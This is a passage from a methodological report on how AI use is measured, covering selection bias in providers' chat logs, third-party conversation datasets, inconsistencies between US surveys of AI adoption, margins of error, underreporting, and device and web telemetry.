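Correcting for occupation lowered the estimate from 40% to 24%, and including non-users lowered it further to 9.6%. The second correction requires data that the log doesn't contain.

Yin and Ogut's reweighting corrects only for occupation. It reduced the employment effect by 93% for the composite score, from 0.139 to 0.010 points, and by 42% for Copilot, from 0.191 to 0.110 points. They had predicted a smaller change for Copilot because its mix of occupations was closer to the workforce's, but two cases are a weak test of that prediction. Massenkoff and McCrory had found that an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with projected job growth 0.70 percentage points lower over the decade to 2034. Reweighting reduced that difference to 0.38 points. When Yin and Ogut replaced the score with the share of workers who reported using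 AI at work in a survey, the relationship reversed, and occupations with more AI use had projected growth 1.67 points higher.

The correction also changes which jobs appear most exposed. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are near the top of the original ranking, while customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead the reweighted one. A government that used the original ranking to allocate a hypothetical $10 billion for retraining would spend 39% of it on occupations that the reweighted ranking doesn't identify as exposed. But the three occupations that lead the reweighted ranking are all very large, so it may partly measure how many people hold a job rather than how much of the job AI could do.

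Even a perfect correction for occupation would leave differences between people in the same occupation. Yin and Ogut describe the score from a log roughly as follows:

score from log = representation ratio × exposure of the tasks in the log

Suppose AI could do or help with 30% of the work in an occupation with a ratio of 9.5. If the tasks in the log were typical of the occupation, the score would be 9.5 × 0.30 = 2.85, and dividing by 9.5 would recover the correct 0.30. But people tend to bring AI the tasks it does well. If AI could do or help with 40% of the work in the log, the score would be 3.8, and dividing by 9.5 would give 0.40 instead of 0.30.

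Such differences are probably large. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US workers about their tasks and found some AI use in most occupations, but in most of these fewer than half of the workers used it. The accountants in a provider's log may therefore be quite unlike the accountants outside it, and giving them more weight does not correct for that difference.

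### The bounds and their assumption

Because reweighting leaves this second error in place, Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range that contains the true effect. The range is 0.01 to 0.14 points for employment after 2022 and 0.38 to 0.70 points for projected job growth.

The range depends on Yin and Ogut's assumption that the remaining error, from selection within occupations, biases the estimate in the same direction as selection between occupations and does not change which of the two estimates is larger. They argue that this is plausible because early users probably choose the most rewarding tasks whatever their job, but acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption with the data companies currently release.

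However, assuming that both errors run in the same direction does not seem to be enough to place the true effect between the original and reweighted estimates. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 points, selection between occupations adds 0.06, and selection within occupations adds 0.03. If the errors add up, the original estimate is 0.14. Reweighting removes the 0.06 and leaves 0.08, so the true effect is outside the range of 0.08 to 0.14.

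The true effect can lie in the range between the raw and reweighted estimates only if the error that remains after reweighting is in the opposite direction from the error that reweighting removes. For example, if the true effect is 0.05, selection between occupations adds 0.13, and selection within occupations subtracts 0.04, then the raw estimate is 0.14 and the reweighted estimate is 0.01. Without evidence about the direction of the remaining error, the range is best read as a measure of how much a result depends on the mix of occupations in the log.

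### Why more data does not help

Chat logs are so large that it is tempting to expect these errors to average out. Yin and Ogut explain why they do not by citing a result that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018. It applies to any average taken from part of a population:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that appears in the data. The standard deviation measures how much people differ in the outcome, and the correlation measures how strongly the outcome is associated with being in the data, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a random sample the correlation is close to zero, because people are selected purely by chance.

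Suppose 30% of a country's workers delegate tasks to AI, and a provider's log covers 10% of all workers. People who delegate are slightly more likely to be in the log, with a correlation of 0.05. This would be the case if the log covered 12.3% of those who delegate and 9.0% of those who do not. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 30% share is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46, so the error is:

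0.05 × √(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × 0.46 = 0.069

The log would put the share at 36.9%, almost 7 percentage points too high. To judge how bad this is, an analyst can work out how small a random sample would have to be to have a typical error of the same size. The typical error of a random sample of *n* people is the standard deviation ÷ √*n*. Setting the two errors equal gives:

n = f ÷ ((1 − f) × correlation²) = 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.0025) ≈ 44

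An estimate from the log is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 44 people. The formula does not include population size, so the result is the same for a log of 100,000 people in a country with 1 million workers and a log of 10 million people in a country with 100 million workers. The larger log is more misleading because the usual formula for a random sample of 10 million gives a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points.

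Collecting more conversations from the same people does not change this calculation. Adding users reduces the error only if they make the log more like the population. If the provider doubled its users in both groups, the log would cover 24.6% of the people who delegate and 18% of the others, but the estimated share would still be 36.9%. (The correlation would rise to 0.075, which cancels the benefit of the larger *f*.)

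Yin and Ogut show that combining several providers' logs can reduce the error to the extent that the providers' users differ. If computing had a ratio of 9.5 at one provider and 1.5 at another, the average would be 5.5, which is better than 9.5 but still far from 1. The combined logs would also still leave out people who use no AI.

### Comparing a worker survey with the logs

Bick and colleagues checked the logs against the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers about 5,000 US adults in each round, including non-users. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation in O*NET. Workers selected the tasks they performed and then those they regularly used AI for.

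Bick and colleagues then compared how AI use was distributed across tasks in the survey and in published data on Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of sources, including pairs of company logs, where 1 would be a perfect match. The companies' methods account for some of this. According to *Where can AI be used?*, Anthropic sorts conversations into its own hierarchy of detailed tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI match each one to a shorter list of broader activities. But Microsoft and OpenAI use the same list, so this difference in classification can't explain why their results differ.

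A few general tasks also account for much of the AI use in the chat logs. The ten most common tasks make up 46% to 61% of use, compared with 22% in the survey. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents", although O*NET lists that task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers.

Bick and colleagues trace this to O*NET's task descriptions, which combine an activity, such as editing, with its purpose in an occupation. A lawyer who pastes in a clause and asks for clearer wording is drafting a legal document, and a scientist who does the same with a paragraph is writing up research. The classifier usually has the text of the conversation but not the user's job, so it is likely to label both as editing.

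Yin and Ogut treat this as separate from the mix of users because it concerns how companies label tasks, not who uses the product. In practice the two problems are hard to separate. Anthropic's occupation shares come from task labels, so if a classifier labels the lawyer's request as editing, the representation ratio falls for lawyers and rises for occupations that have editing as an official task. Reweighting then corrects for a shortage of lawyers that may not exist.

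However, the survey counts people while the logs count conversations or messages, so the low correlations do not show that the survey is right and the logs are wrong. If 100 workers each use AI once for one task and 10 workers each use it 20 times for another, the first task is ten times as common in the survey (100 people to 10) but half as common in a log (100 conversations to 200). The survey also asks only about ten tasks from the worker's own occupation, so it misses uses such as a marketing manager's use of AI to write code. OpenAI's data on business users suggest that such cases are common.

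Bick and colleagues suggest using logs to study basic activities such as writing or looking up information. Earlier rounds of the survey found that writing was workers' most common use of AI, which agrees with the ChatGPT data. Bick and colleagues recommend asking workers directly for comparisons between occupations.

### Collections that span several providers

Researchers have also gathered conversations without relying on the companies. These collections can cover several providers, and outsiders can reanalyse them. But people or conversations enter each collection in a different way, and some collections are more selective than a provider's log.

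*ShareChat* consists of conversations that people made public with a chatbot's "share" function. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a version with 129,584 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, of which 73% are from ChatGPT, 11% from Perplexity, 10% from Grok, 5% from Gemini and less than 1% from Claude. These percentages depend on how often each product's users publish their chats, so they are not market shares. Users also choose which conversations to share. Someone might publish a funny story or a useful recipe but would be unlikely to publish a chat about a dispute with their landlord, so the collection probably underrepresents private matters even among people who share a lot.

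ShareChat contains conversations from the products people actually use. *ShareChat* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection, criticises earlier datasets for offering every model through the same plain website. One of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations with 25 models. The tools built into a product affect what people do with it, so behaviour on such a site may not match behaviour in the real apps.

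*WildChat* offered people free access to a chatbot if they agreed to let researchers collect their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 37,845 conversations from Australia in the data, which run from April 2023 to July 2025 and include the time, the model, the country and a scrambled version of the user's internet address. The offer probably appealed most to people who wanted to use a paid model without paying and did not mind an unfamiliar website. Someone with a ChatGPT subscription had little reason to use it. People could also use WildChat for some questions and another chatbot for the rest, so someone with few conversations in the data may still have used AI heavily.

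The AI Observatory pools 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. Guo reports that the conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and contain 85,633 exchanges (a prompt and a response). Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that there was no independent source to corroborate the companies' reports. Researchers can apply one classifier to the pooled conversations with different companies' models, which would remove the differences in definitions that make the published percentages hard to compare. However, the dataset averages fewer than 500 conversations per model and about five per user.

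Pooling also makes any overall percentage depend on the size of each dataset. Suppose coding makes up 40% of conversations in one dataset and 10% in another. If 9,000 conversations come from the first and 1,000 from the second, coding makes up 37% of the total. If the sizes are reversed, it makes up 13%. Neither figure describes a real population, because the sizes depend on how much data each research team collected.

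Software developers use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models. Researchers could use its data to see when an application switches from one company's model to another's, which would look like a loss of use in the first company's log and growth in the second's. But the data leaves out people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps and companies that buy directly from a provider. A single OpenRouter customer may also run an application with a million users, so the number of requests or the volume of text is a poor measure of how many people use AI.

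Researchers can also ask people to donate their whole chat history. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (not the 2025 OpenAI study of the same name), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They argue that WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and collections of shared chats skew towards technical users, because people had to choose an unusual website or choose to publish their chats. Donated histories avoid both problems, but they depend on who agrees to donate. They recruited people who did small paid jobs online. Two thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. These donors were less likely than adults in general to have salaried office jobs, so the share of work conversations was probably lower than it would be among office workers.

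Donated histories let researchers count people. The average donor had 162 conversations and the median donor only 60, so a minority of heavy users produced most of the data. An analyst can calculate each person's share of delegated tasks and average across people, so that someone with 2,000 conversations counts no more than someone with 20. Complete histories also cover several years. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to do a task did not grow between late 2022 and early 2026. However, the donors may have started to delegate work to other companies' products, which this finding does not cover.

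Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is the largest collection of this kind in the United States, with a year of ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026, shared by 73,852 people. Its results differ greatly depending on whether conversations or people are counted. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but 49% of people had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject.

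Meng's formula applies to volunteers too. The published figures cover 65,689 adults, or about 0.025% of the roughly 267 million US adults. If a researcher used them to describe all US adults, a correlation of just 0.001 between taking part and the outcome would make the panel only as accurate as a random sample of about 246 people. For a share near 50%, the typical error would be about 3 percentage points. Reweighting by age and other known traits could reduce this error, but people who agree to share their chats may use ChatGPT differently from people of the same age who refuse.

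## Designing and reading surveys of AI use

Surveys can include the non-users whom chat logs miss, but three US polls from the first half of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In February, Gottfried and colleagues at Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults ever use a chatbot and 24% use one daily. In March, Ipsos, polling for Epoch AI, found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week. In May, Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) put past-week use at 65%. Pew's 49% is the lowest of the three figures for overall use, though it should be the highest, since anyone who used a chatbot last week presumably "ever" uses one.

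| | Pew | Ipsos for Epoch AI | Edison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 17 to 23 February | 3 to 6 March | 14 to 18 May |
| Adults surveyed | 5,119 | 2,021 | 1,030 |
| What people reported | Whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot" | Which of ten named AI services they had used in the past week | Which AI platforms they had used in the past week |
| Share using AI | 49% | 50% | 65% |

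### Why the three polls differ

The date accounts for much of the gap between Ipsos and Edison. PPC Land (2026) reports that an earlier Edison wave, from 5 to 9 February, found 52%, close to the Ipsos figure a month later. Most of the gap therefore opened up within Edison's own series, in about three months. Each wave had about 1,000 respondents, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about 5 percentage points, and chance is very unlikely to explain a rise of 13. (It does make Edison's headline rise of 36 million people less exact. The range is roughly 22 to 50 million.)

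Some of the rise in Edison's figures is probably real. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August in the Epoch AI/Ipsos polls. But Edison also added Meta AI to its list of platforms on 10 March, and by May 14% of adults reported using it. If a quarter of them used nothing else on the list, the addition alone raised the total by 3.5 points.

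*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) also gives 65% for past-week use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its survey has the same dates as Edison's, 14 to 18 May, so both figures may come from the same interviews. Until someone shows otherwise, it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence. The report also compares the 65% with 52% in early 2025, whereas Edison's 52% is from February 2026. If both starting points are right, use did not grow for a year and then rose 13 points in three months.

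The near-agreement between Pew and Ipsos is partly a coincidence, because Pew asked about chatbots and Ipsos asked about AI services. Some people who ticked Google Gemini in the Ipsos survey had only seen an AI summary above their search results.

The two polls, taken two weeks apart, also differ widely on how often people use AI. Pew's 24% are people who chose "about once a day" or a more frequent option. Ipsos asked users on how many days they had used AI in the past week, and 16% of them, or 8% of all adults, answered six or seven. Pew's figure for daily use is three times Ipsos's. Someone who uses a chatbot on most working days might honestly choose "about once a day" for Pew but report only four or five days to Ipsos. Counting days in a stated week is probably more accurate because it relies less on a general impression.

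### Choosing the words

Pew's survey shows how much estimates of AI use depend on whether the question asks about "artificial intelligence" or chatbots. When Pew asked people how often they interact with artificial intelligence, 66% chose several times a week or more. When it asked the same people about chatbots, 34% did. An analyst could cite either figure as the rate of regular AI use.

The verb in a survey question also affects the answers. In a poll from the same month, YouGov found that 63% of Americans have used AI and 23% use it regularly. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 has used AI, but might well answer no to Pew's "Do you ever use".

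"AI" also means different things to different respondents. Pew asked people what type of AI first came to mind, and 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 3% search engines. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents. A general question about AI may therefore get answers about chatbots. Dana, the data analyst who handed a script to a coding agent, could easily leave the agent out when answering.

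Naming products helps people remember them, but the list has to be updated as the market changes, as Edison's late addition of Meta AI shows. Long lists also tire respondents. To keep the interview short, Pew asked everyone about ChatGPT but only a random half of the sample about each of the other six chatbots (Pew Research Center 2026, questionnaire). One half was asked about Claude, Copilot and Character.ai, and the other about Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. Nobody was asked about both Claude and Gemini, so the survey can't measure how many people use both. Researchers need that overlap to estimate the total number of users from the figures for each service.

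The *recall period* is the stretch of time a question covers. A longer period includes more occasional users. Someone who uses AI on one random day every two weeks has a 50% chance of appearing in a past-week figure and is almost certain to appear in a past-month one. Such people are common. In the Ipsos poll, 34% of past-week users had used AI on only one day. But longer periods are also harder for people to remember. If a question states no period, each respondent has to choose one.

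Respondents may also be answering for other people. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, based on a US Census Bureau survey from June 2025. The survey counted people who said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. If each adult in a two-adult household had a 35% chance of using AI, independently of the other, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.65² = 58%. A household figure of 57% could therefore go with a personal figure of about 35%. (Couples probably influence each other, so the real personal figure is likely to be higher than that.)

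### Follow-up questions and fictitious services

Google, Microsoft and Meta put AI inside products that people already use, so a tick next to "Gemini" or "Copilot" is ambiguous. Ipsos therefore asked people who ticked these services how they had reached them, and allowed more than one answer:

| How people used the service | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed a question on its own site or app | 39% | 42% | 21% |
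| Saw an AI answer while searching | 47% | 23% | 40% |
| Used it inside another product | 32% | 61% | 55% |

An analyst can use these answers to estimate how many "Gemini users" had only seen a search summary. The share is at most 47%, the percentage who mentioned summaries. The other answers (39% + 32% + 5% not sure + 3% other) cover at most 79% of Gemini users, so the share is at least 21%. Since 21% of all adults ticked Gemini, between 4% and 10% of all adults counted as Gemini users because of summaries alone. Some of them also used ChatGPT or another service, so removing summaries would lower the 50% total by less than that.

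Whether a survey should exclude the AI overviews in search engines depends on its purpose. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used a questionnaire with instructions for respondents to exclude them. That suits a study of which tools people choose to use, but would be wrong for a study of where people get their information.

Epoch AI also includes a fictitious service in its lists. Anyone who ticks it is probably not reading carefully, and Ipsos removes those respondents before delivering the data. Careless answers distort the estimates for small providers most. If 1% of respondents ticked boxes at random and half of them ticked any given service, ChatGPT's 31% would barely change, but a service that 1% of people used would show up as about 1.5%.

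The March questionnaire lists a service named Clarity AI that may be a decoy, though Epoch AI's documentation does not name the decoy it used. Fewer than 0.5% of respondents reported using Clarity AI in the past week, but later in the interview 25 people reported having a paid subscription to it, compared with 44 for Claude. A few of the 25 may have had a real product in mind. If most were careless, some of the 44 who reported a Claude subscription probably were too.

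A decoy catches people who tick too many options, but not those who tick "I have not used an AI service" to finish sooner. Anyone who has taken many surveys can guess that answering yes leads to more questions.

### How rewording breaks a trend

In its newest wave, Epoch AI surveyed 2,015 adults from 9 to 11 October 2026. The wave is the first in a monthly series that will repeat the same core questions. For this series, Epoch AI changed several questions from its earlier polls. "Past week" became "past 7 days". The top option for days of use changed from "nearly every day (6-7 days)" to "5 or more days". One question about who pays for AI services used at work replaced separate questions for each service.

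The new scale makes it impossible to extend Edelman's series on near-daily use. Suppose that 19% of adults used AI on six or seven days a week in August and another 6% on exactly five. If nobody changed their habits, the top category in October would include both groups, or 25% of adults. A reader comparing the two figures would see a 6-point rise caused entirely by the new scale.

The change from "past week" to "past 7 days" might slightly raise the reported figure even if behaviour is identical. Respondents who heard "past week" on a Friday might have counted only the days since Monday, whereas "past 7 days" clearly goes back to the previous Friday.

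Pollsters can measure such effects by asking a random half of one wave the old question and the other half the new one. If the old question gave 60% and the new one 63%, an analyst could add 3 points to the earlier results before comparing them with later ones. Without this overlap, it is best to treat October as the start of a new series.

When a survey question's wording changes, knowing the likely direction of the effect is sometimes enough to establish a trend. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, while the question changed from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use". The new wording probably excludes some people who tried a chatbot and gave up, which would lower the result. Chatbot use therefore almost certainly grew, perhaps by more than 16 points.

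Changing the sample can distort a comparison between surveys as much as changing the wording. Epoch AI's first poll, run with Blue Rose Research in November and December 2025, found that 3,382 of 5,660 adults had used an AI service in the past week, or 60% before weighting. Its second poll, run with Ipsos three months later, found 50%. This drop doesn't show that AI use fell, because the first poll was an online survey weighted to represent registered voters, and the second used a different kind of panel to represent all adults.

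### Probability panels and opt-in panels

Pew, Ipsos and Edison all use *probability panels*. The organisers pick home addresses (or, for some members of Edison's panel, phone numbers) at random and invite the people they reach, and nobody else can join. In an *opt-in panel*, people sign up themselves, usually online and for small payments. These people spend time online and are comfortable with new websites, so they may also be more likely to use AI.

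Random invitations do not guarantee a random sample, because most people decline. Gottfried and colleagues report the losses at each stage. Of those invited to Pew's recruitment surveys, 12% responded. Of those respondents, 74% agreed to join the panel, 40% of the people who joined were still active by February 2026, and 87% of the panelists sampled for the AI survey completed it:

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87 = 3%

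Pew corrects for this by weighting the answers to match the population on age, education, race, voting, internet use and other traits. Weighting by how often people use the internet is especially useful because people who are rarely online are unlikely to use chatbots. Pew also interviews some people by phone and some in Spanish. Ipsos conducted its March survey only in English, and its published list of weighting traits does not include internet use.

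The main opt-in survey of AI at work is the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick and colleagues used to check the companies' chat logs. It has run since 2020 and has included questions about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Each round has about 5,000 respondents aged 18 to 64, who come from an online panel of about 15 million people run by the survey company Qualtrics. Each completed survey costs $5.50, and the respondent receives 30% to 50% of that.

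In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming take several steps to try to make their results representative, since they do not treat this panel as a random sample. Qualtrics invites people so that the sample resembles the population on traits such as sex, age, education and income. They report that Qualtrics also automatically drops anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time or will not promise to give their best answers. The questions on jobs and pay use the wording of the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly labour survey, so the researchers can compare their results with a trusted benchmark.

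They then weight the answers to match that benchmark by *raking*. This method adjusts the weights until the sample has the right share of women, then adjusts them again for age, which slightly changes the share of women, and repeats the cycle until all the traits match. Occupation is one of these traits, and weighting raises the correlation between occupation shares in the two surveys from 0.85 to 1.00.

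The weights force the survey to match the targeted traits perfectly, so that match is not evidence of quality. The survey's close agreement with government data on earnings, job tenure and working from home is better evidence, because the weights did not target those traits. Its figure for ChatGPT use is also close to one from a survey that recruited people through random addresses. However, people who take paid online surveys could still use AI more at work than others with the same job, age and income.

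### Asking about each worker's main tasks

O*NET lists 2,040 detailed work activities, too many to ask each worker about in a survey. Bick and colleagues therefore first identify each worker's occupation, then ask only about the ten most important activities in it.

As workers begin typing their job titles, they see suggestions from a list of more than 40,000. About 40% pick one. The rest see the five occupations that best fit their job title and industry. About 4% of all workers reject every option, and the researchers leave them out.

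O*NET does not rate the importance of these activities directly, but it does rate the importance of the narrower tasks behind them. If an activity covers two of the bookkeeper's tasks, with importance scores of 4 and 3, Bick and colleagues score it 3.5. The bookkeeper sees the ten highest-scoring activities, marks those she performs, and then marks those for which she regularly uses generative AI. The result is an adoption rate for each activity:

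adoption rate = workers who use AI for the activity ÷ workers who perform it

Suppose a survey shows 200 workers the task "prepare financial documents", and 120 of them do it, 48 of them with AI. The adoption rate is 48 ÷ 120 = 40%, but a chat log could supply only the 48. Dividing by all 200 would give 24%, which would lump together workers who do the task without AI and workers who don't do it.

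People choose from prepared lists, so their answers can be compared between rounds. Each activity's share of all activities performed hardly changed, and the shares in the November 2025 round had correlations of about 0.98 with those in the other three.

"Regularly use" still covers a wide range of reliance. In July 2026, Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed adults more directly about delegation, covering ten common work tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that for 20% of them, AI now handles at least one task that previously went to a coworker or contractor. Such a task may never have been the respondent's own, so this figure is weak evidence of whether the respondent is losing practice. The March poll provides closer evidence, since 20% of employed AI users said that AI now does parts of their job that they used to do themselves.

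### Comparing figures for workers

Estimates from surveys of workers vary as much as those from surveys of all adults. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks by March 2026. The Bureau defined AI broadly, including voice recognition and virtual agents. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year.

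| Survey | Date | What counts as use at work | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Has ever used AI for any of 11 tasks | 55% |
| Gallup | July to September 2026 | Uses AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Bick and colleagues | April to June 2026 | Uses generative AI for the job | 45% |
| Pew | February 2026 | Ever uses chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |

Part of the spread disappears when the recall period is the same. In the Census survey, 55% of workers had ever used AI for a job task, and 30% of those had not used it in the previous week. Past-week users were therefore 0.55 × 0.70 = 38.5% of all workers, close to the 35% that Allen reported for generative AI in November 2025.

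Daily use is again the least consistent measure. In the Census survey, 24% of those who had ever used AI for a job task used it every day in the previous week, or 13% of all workers. Gallup's figure is 16%. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives 23% for November 2025, from a question about how often people use AI at their workplace. Allen's figure for the same month is 12%.

### Margins of error

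Every survey result would have been slightly different if other people had happened to answer. The *margin of error* describes how much. At the usual 95% level, it is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share and *n* is the number of respondents. The margin is 2 points if 95 out of 100 random samples would give a result within 2 points of the truth.

Weighting makes the margin larger. A person with a weight of 3 counts as three people but supplies only one person's information. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula converts a weighted sample into the size of an unweighted one with the same precision:

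effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Suppose 500 respondents have a weight of 1.5 and 500 have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 1,000. The squared weights add up to 500 × 2.25 + 500 × 0.25 = 1,250. The effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,250 = 800, so weighting reduces precision as much as dropping 200 interviews would. The ratio 1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.25 is the *design effect*.

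For the March poll, Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.02, so the 2,021 interviews were worth 2,021 ÷ 1.02 = 1,981. For the finding that 50% had used AI in the past week:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,981) = 2.2 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between 47.8% and 52.2%. Edison's May survey had a design effect of 1.4, so its 1,030 interviews were only as precise as a simple random sample of 736, with a margin of error of 3.6 points.

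In the same Ipsos poll, 3% of adults had used Claude:

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,981) = 0.75 percentage points

This margin of 0.75 points is a quarter of the 3% estimate, whereas 2.2 points is only about a twentieth of 50%. Among 267 million adults, the range of 2.25% to 3.75% corresponds to between 6 million and 10 million Claude users. For such small shares, Epoch AI uses a slightly different method, the Wilson interval, which can never fall below zero. At the 95% level, it gives about 2.3% to 3.8%. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower, so its ranges look more precise than those of pollsters who use 95%.

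The problem is worse for questions about what Claude users do, because 3% of 2,021 people is only about 61. If half of them delegated tasks, the margin of error would be nearly 13 points, and the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 63%. Ipsos does not publish results for groups of fewer than 100, so its follow-up answers for Grok (91 users) and Perplexity (41) are missing. A national survey of ordinary size can show that a small provider has users, but it can't show much about how they rely on it.

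Small movements in a trend need the same caution. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of workers using generative AI fell from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0% in the fourth. With about 3,500 workers in each round, the margin on that difference is at least 2.2 points, so the fall could easily be noise. The later rise to 45.2% could not. (The published series gives the latest value to ten decimal places.)

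None of these margins covers errors from question wording, faulty memory or people refusing to take part. An opt-in sample can have a small calculated margin and still be off by several percentage points because, like a large chat log, it may not represent the population.

### When people underreport their use

Some respondents may know they use AI but prefer not to admit it. Researchers call this *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. There is some reason to expect it here, because Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of people who use large language models feel at times that they are cheating, and 51% at least sometimes feel that they are being lazy or taking shortcuts.

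Ling, Kale and Imas looked for this bias in a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. They asked 338 students about their own AI use and their peers', on the theory that people are more candid about others than about themselves. The students reported less use for themselves than for their peers, which is consistent with underreporting.

But students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. The gap can be split into two parts:

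gap = (true use − reported own use) + (estimated peer use − true use)

Suppose that in a class of 100, 50 students say they use AI, but students guess, on average, that 70 do. The true number could be 70, with 20 students hiding their use, or 50, with everyone answering honestly and the guesses 20 too high. It could also be anywhere in between, and the two survey answers alone can't show which. A student who often hears classmates talk about ChatGPT, and never hears anyone mention not using it, could overestimate even if everyone answered honestly. Comparing self-reports with the same people's browsing records would be a better test.

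Students also differ from most other groups because admitting to AI use can mean admitting to breaking a rule. A retired person has little reason to hide using AI to find a recipe, and an employee whose manager is keen on AI might exaggerate their use.

Underreporting could distort trends as well as levels. Suppose 60% of a population uses AI throughout, but the share of users who hide it falls from 20% to 10% as AI becomes more acceptable. Reported use would rise from 48% to 54% although actual use had not changed.

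### When people do not notice the AI

Other respondents do not report using AI because they do not know they have used it. In Pew's survey, more adults read AI search summaries (60%) than use chatbots (49%), so a headline figure based on chatbots misses many people who read summaries. The 10% who were not sure whether they read summaries are a minimum estimate of how many people cannot tell, because anyone who read one without recognising it would have answered no.

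The Ipsos poll shows how easily a survey can miss such use. It asked only people who had already ticked Gemini about summaries in Google Search, and 47% of them, or about 10% of all adults, had seen one in the past week. Pew's 60% covers any search engine and any period, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Many people who read the summaries probably do not connect them with the name Gemini. A follow-up question can remove people who ticked a service by mistake, but people who use the service and failed to tick it are never asked.

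Pollsters can get better answers by describing what a product does. Before asking about thermostats, Pew explained that some use AI to learn a household's heating and cooling patterns, and gave Google's Nest as an example. Of people with a thermostat, 13% reported having one that uses AI and 4% were not sure. The same approach would work for a word processor that offers to finish sentences or an inbox that drafts replies. It cannot work for AI that people never see, such as a system that ranks their job applications.

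## Measuring use from devices, browsers and web traffic

Telemetry is activity data that devices and software collect automatically. Unlike surveys, it doesn't rely on people's memory, but it covers only some devices and programs, so researchers have to estimate the rest. How much they have to estimate differs greatly between panels, operating-system data and modelled web traffic.

### Three kinds of telemetry

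The most detailed records come from *consenting panels*, whose members agree to install tracking software. In one such study, Pew Research Center (2025) had participants connect their personal devices through a VPN, which routes internet traffic through another company's computers. The data covers only web browsers and may miss work devices. It also leaves out pages that require a login, which probably include many chatbot conversations.

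Some tracking software saves the page as well as its address. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes a browser extension that records clicks, scrolling and a copy of each page as the participant saw it. Researchers could check these copies for AI search summaries, whereas repeating the same search later might produce a different page. More than 1,000 people have taken part. The extension hides page content on sensitive sites, and participants can pause recording for 15 minutes at a time. If people pause it before asking a chatbot about their health, the records will understate how much they use AI for private matters.

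*Operating-system data* comes from the software that runs the device. Microsoft receives diagnostic data from Windows computers unless their users opt out. Microsoft's estimates of AI use draw on more than a billion devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

*Modelled traffic* comes from companies such as Similarweb and Semrush, which sell estimates of how many people visit each website. Similarweb combines its own panel of millions of internet users with data from partner websites and public information.

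| | Consenting panels | Operating-system data | Modelled traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Pages visited, with times | Visits to listed AI sites and apps | Visits by panel members and to partner websites |
| Who is in it | People who agreed to tracking | Windows users who share diagnostic data | Panel members and visitors to partner websites |
| What researchers infer | The purpose of a visit and the behaviour of people outside the panel | Use on phones and other computers | Total visitors in each country and the overlap between sites |

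Dana, the data analyst from the first section, uses AI heavily but would be hard to find in any of these records. A panel that tracked only her home computer would miss her AI use on her phone and at work. Microsoft might count her because she uses Copilot at the office, but only if her employer lets Windows send diagnostic data. An estimate of visitors to chatbot websites would miss her because she uses ChatGPT through an app and her coding agent doesn't need a browser.

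### Household browsing before and after ChatGPT

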